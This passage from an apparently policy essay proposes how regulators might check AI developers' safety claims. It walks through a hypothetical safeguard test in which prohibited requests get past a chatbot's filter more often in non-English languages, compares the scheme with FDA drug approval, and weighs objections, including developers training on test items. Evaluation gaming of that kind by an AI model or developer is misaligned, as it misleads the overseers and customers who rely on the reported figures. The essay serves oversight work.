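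In fact, 48 of the 1,200 requests get through, or 4%. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand. The developer has 20 working days to respond. It reads the transcripts and finds that 30 of the 300 requests in other languages got through, or 10%, compared with 18 of the 900 in English, or 2%. The developer had tested only requests in English.

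The regulator's technical reviewers make the decision. The organisation that wrote the new requests gives evidence but has no vote, because it has an interest in defending its own work. The reviewers let the developer claim to block 98% of prohibited requests in English, as long as the 10% failure rate in other languages appears next to the claim. Both figures are correct, and customers learn more from seeing them together than from either alone.

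An academic could also ask for a review. If the academic tried only 200 requests and 8 got through, the rate would again be 4%, but the gap would not be statistically significant. The regulator could respond to such a result by ordering an official replication. This would give small laboratories a way to raise concerns without requiring the developer to answer every small study.

In Europe, the AI Office could run such a process. The United States has no obvious candidate. CAISI has the technical skill, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in early November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article also described staff reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence. If its reviewers had to answer to politicians, rival companies would have good reason to doubt their decisions.

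### The comparison with drug approval

Medicine has long had a regulator that checks a company's evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer runs the trials and submits the trial plans and individual patient data. FDA statisticians reanalyse the data, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. For decades the agency normally expected two convincing trials, so most applications included something like a replication.

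An AI regulator could copy the FDA's demand for complete data and its rule that the company has to prove its case. Results would also be easier to check, because a testing organisation can send 1,200 requests to a chatbot in a day, whereas the FDA can't repeat a trial on thousands of patients.

Scrutiny is still needed after approval. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a substantial risk of heart problems. A duty to answer conflicting results would help in a case like this only if the company also had to report its own unfavourable results.

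The comparison with drug approval fails mainly because AI models change so fast. An approved drug stays the same molecule for as long as the company sells it, so the FDA can spend about ten months on a standard review. An AI developer may update its model every month and can change a filter overnight. After ten months, the regulator would be ruling on a product that the developer had replaced several times. Attackers also share what works, so a safeguard's failure rate can rise even if the developer changes nothing.

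Faster review would help, but the regulator would also have to tie each claim to a version and require a short test after every update. Suppose the testers sent 300 fresh requests to each new version and compared the failure rate with that from the original 1,200. They would have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to about 6%, but they would often miss a rise to 4%. They would still need to repeat the full replication after a major change, or perhaps once a year.

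### Objections to the scheme

Developers could object that the test materials are dangerous. If the prohibited requests concern nerve agents, the unfiltered model's answers may be more dangerous than the questions, and reproducing the evaluation would give more people access to those answers. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave such details out of its system card if it gave them to an independent body, which would confirm in the card what it had seen. ISED similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It suggests that evaluators publish a description of how they made and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples.

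The confidential tier in the Oxford proposal for NeurIPS works much the same way. The public has to trust the people who saw the evidence, but that is better than trusting only the developer. For the most dangerous tests, the outsiders should work in the developer's or a government's secure facility and take nothing out of it.

Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A large company can easily pay for 1,200 new requests and for people to grade the answers, but a start-up may not be able to. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. Under the graded scheme, a start-up could also make a narrower claim and pay only for disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues found that testers can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so a regulator should not exempt developers just because they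 are small.

For some tests, even a large company can't afford 1,140 trials. The UK AI Security Institute gave models ten attempts at its simulated company networks, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. With ten attempts on each side, testers can reliably detect only very large differences in success rates, such as 10% against 80%. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence for claims about long hacking tasks, and the developer would have to word those claims more cautiously. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost per success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $100, a successful attack costs about $5,000, which many criminals could afford.

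In the worked example, the developer could have released its chatbot at once, stating only that 2% of requests got through in its own test, and waited for review before making the broader claim. Delay would be harder to avoid if the law allowed release only after a replication. Because developers work to tight schedules, the regulator would then need a strict deadline. It would also need an exception for updates that fix a known weakness, so that users would not have to keep using a broken filter while testers check the new one.

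Developers may also train their models on the tests. They could do this without copying any questions, by using published items to generate many similar ones. ISED concludes that evaluators can greatly reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of a test set. If the developer can save new items during the test, evaluators can rely on those items only once.

The testers would therefore need new test items for each major version, or a ban on keeping the items. NIST's AITE programme shows that a public body can run blind tests, but PYMNTS reports that its first phase accepts only a limited number of outside models. A national system for safety claims would need far more capacity.

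The strongest objection is that regulators would lock in immature methods. OpenAI describes the design of harnesses and elicitation methods as an open research area. The international network's July guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, so the 98% claim has no agreed official method behind it. Statistical methods are also changing. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a newer technique often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

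Choosing what to measure is difficult too. Princeton University's comment draws on more than 500 test runs with 14 models, in which accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 but reliability had barely improved. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail the same tasks, which a company can plan for, or may fail unpredictably. If a regulator wrote its rules around average scores, developers would have little reason to make failures more predictable. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming or limit innovation.

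A regulator can avoid some of this by putting the principle in law and the method in guidance that it revises every year. For example, the law might require enough trials to detect a doubling of the failure rate, without prescribing a harness or a formula. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to correct it. Behaviour claims should probably stay at the disclosure grade for now.

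### The case for requiring disclosure alone

A regulator might reasonably require only disclosure. It could do so almost immediately, without a laboratory or panel of reviewers, since lists of what to disclose already exist and agree on most points. Outsiders could then find errors that one appointed tester would miss. Reed and colleagues needed only the system cards and some published scores to show that a reader could easily underestimate o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

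Official checks can also give people false confidence. A customer who sees that a regulator has approved a claim may not read the conditions attached to it. A developer may focus on passing the official replication and neglect risks that the replication doesn't cover. If the regulator is short of staff or under political pressure, its approval could make a weak claim look strong. A disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to trust the regulator's judgement.

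Disclosure works best when outsiders can read the evidence and run the test themselves, but for the most serious claims they often can't do either, because the test items are secret and the version of the model without safeguards never leaves the company. Publication also doesn't make a company respond to critics. Even leading medical journals did not publish most of the correction letters they received about misreported trials.

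A sensible regulator would therefore begin by requiring disclosure for every published safety result. It could require replication only for claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. It could start with safeguard claims such as the 98% figure, which outsiders can test by writing new requests and counting the failures. Developers could be required to answer conflicting results before testing methods improve, because they already have the logs and can explain the discrepancy.
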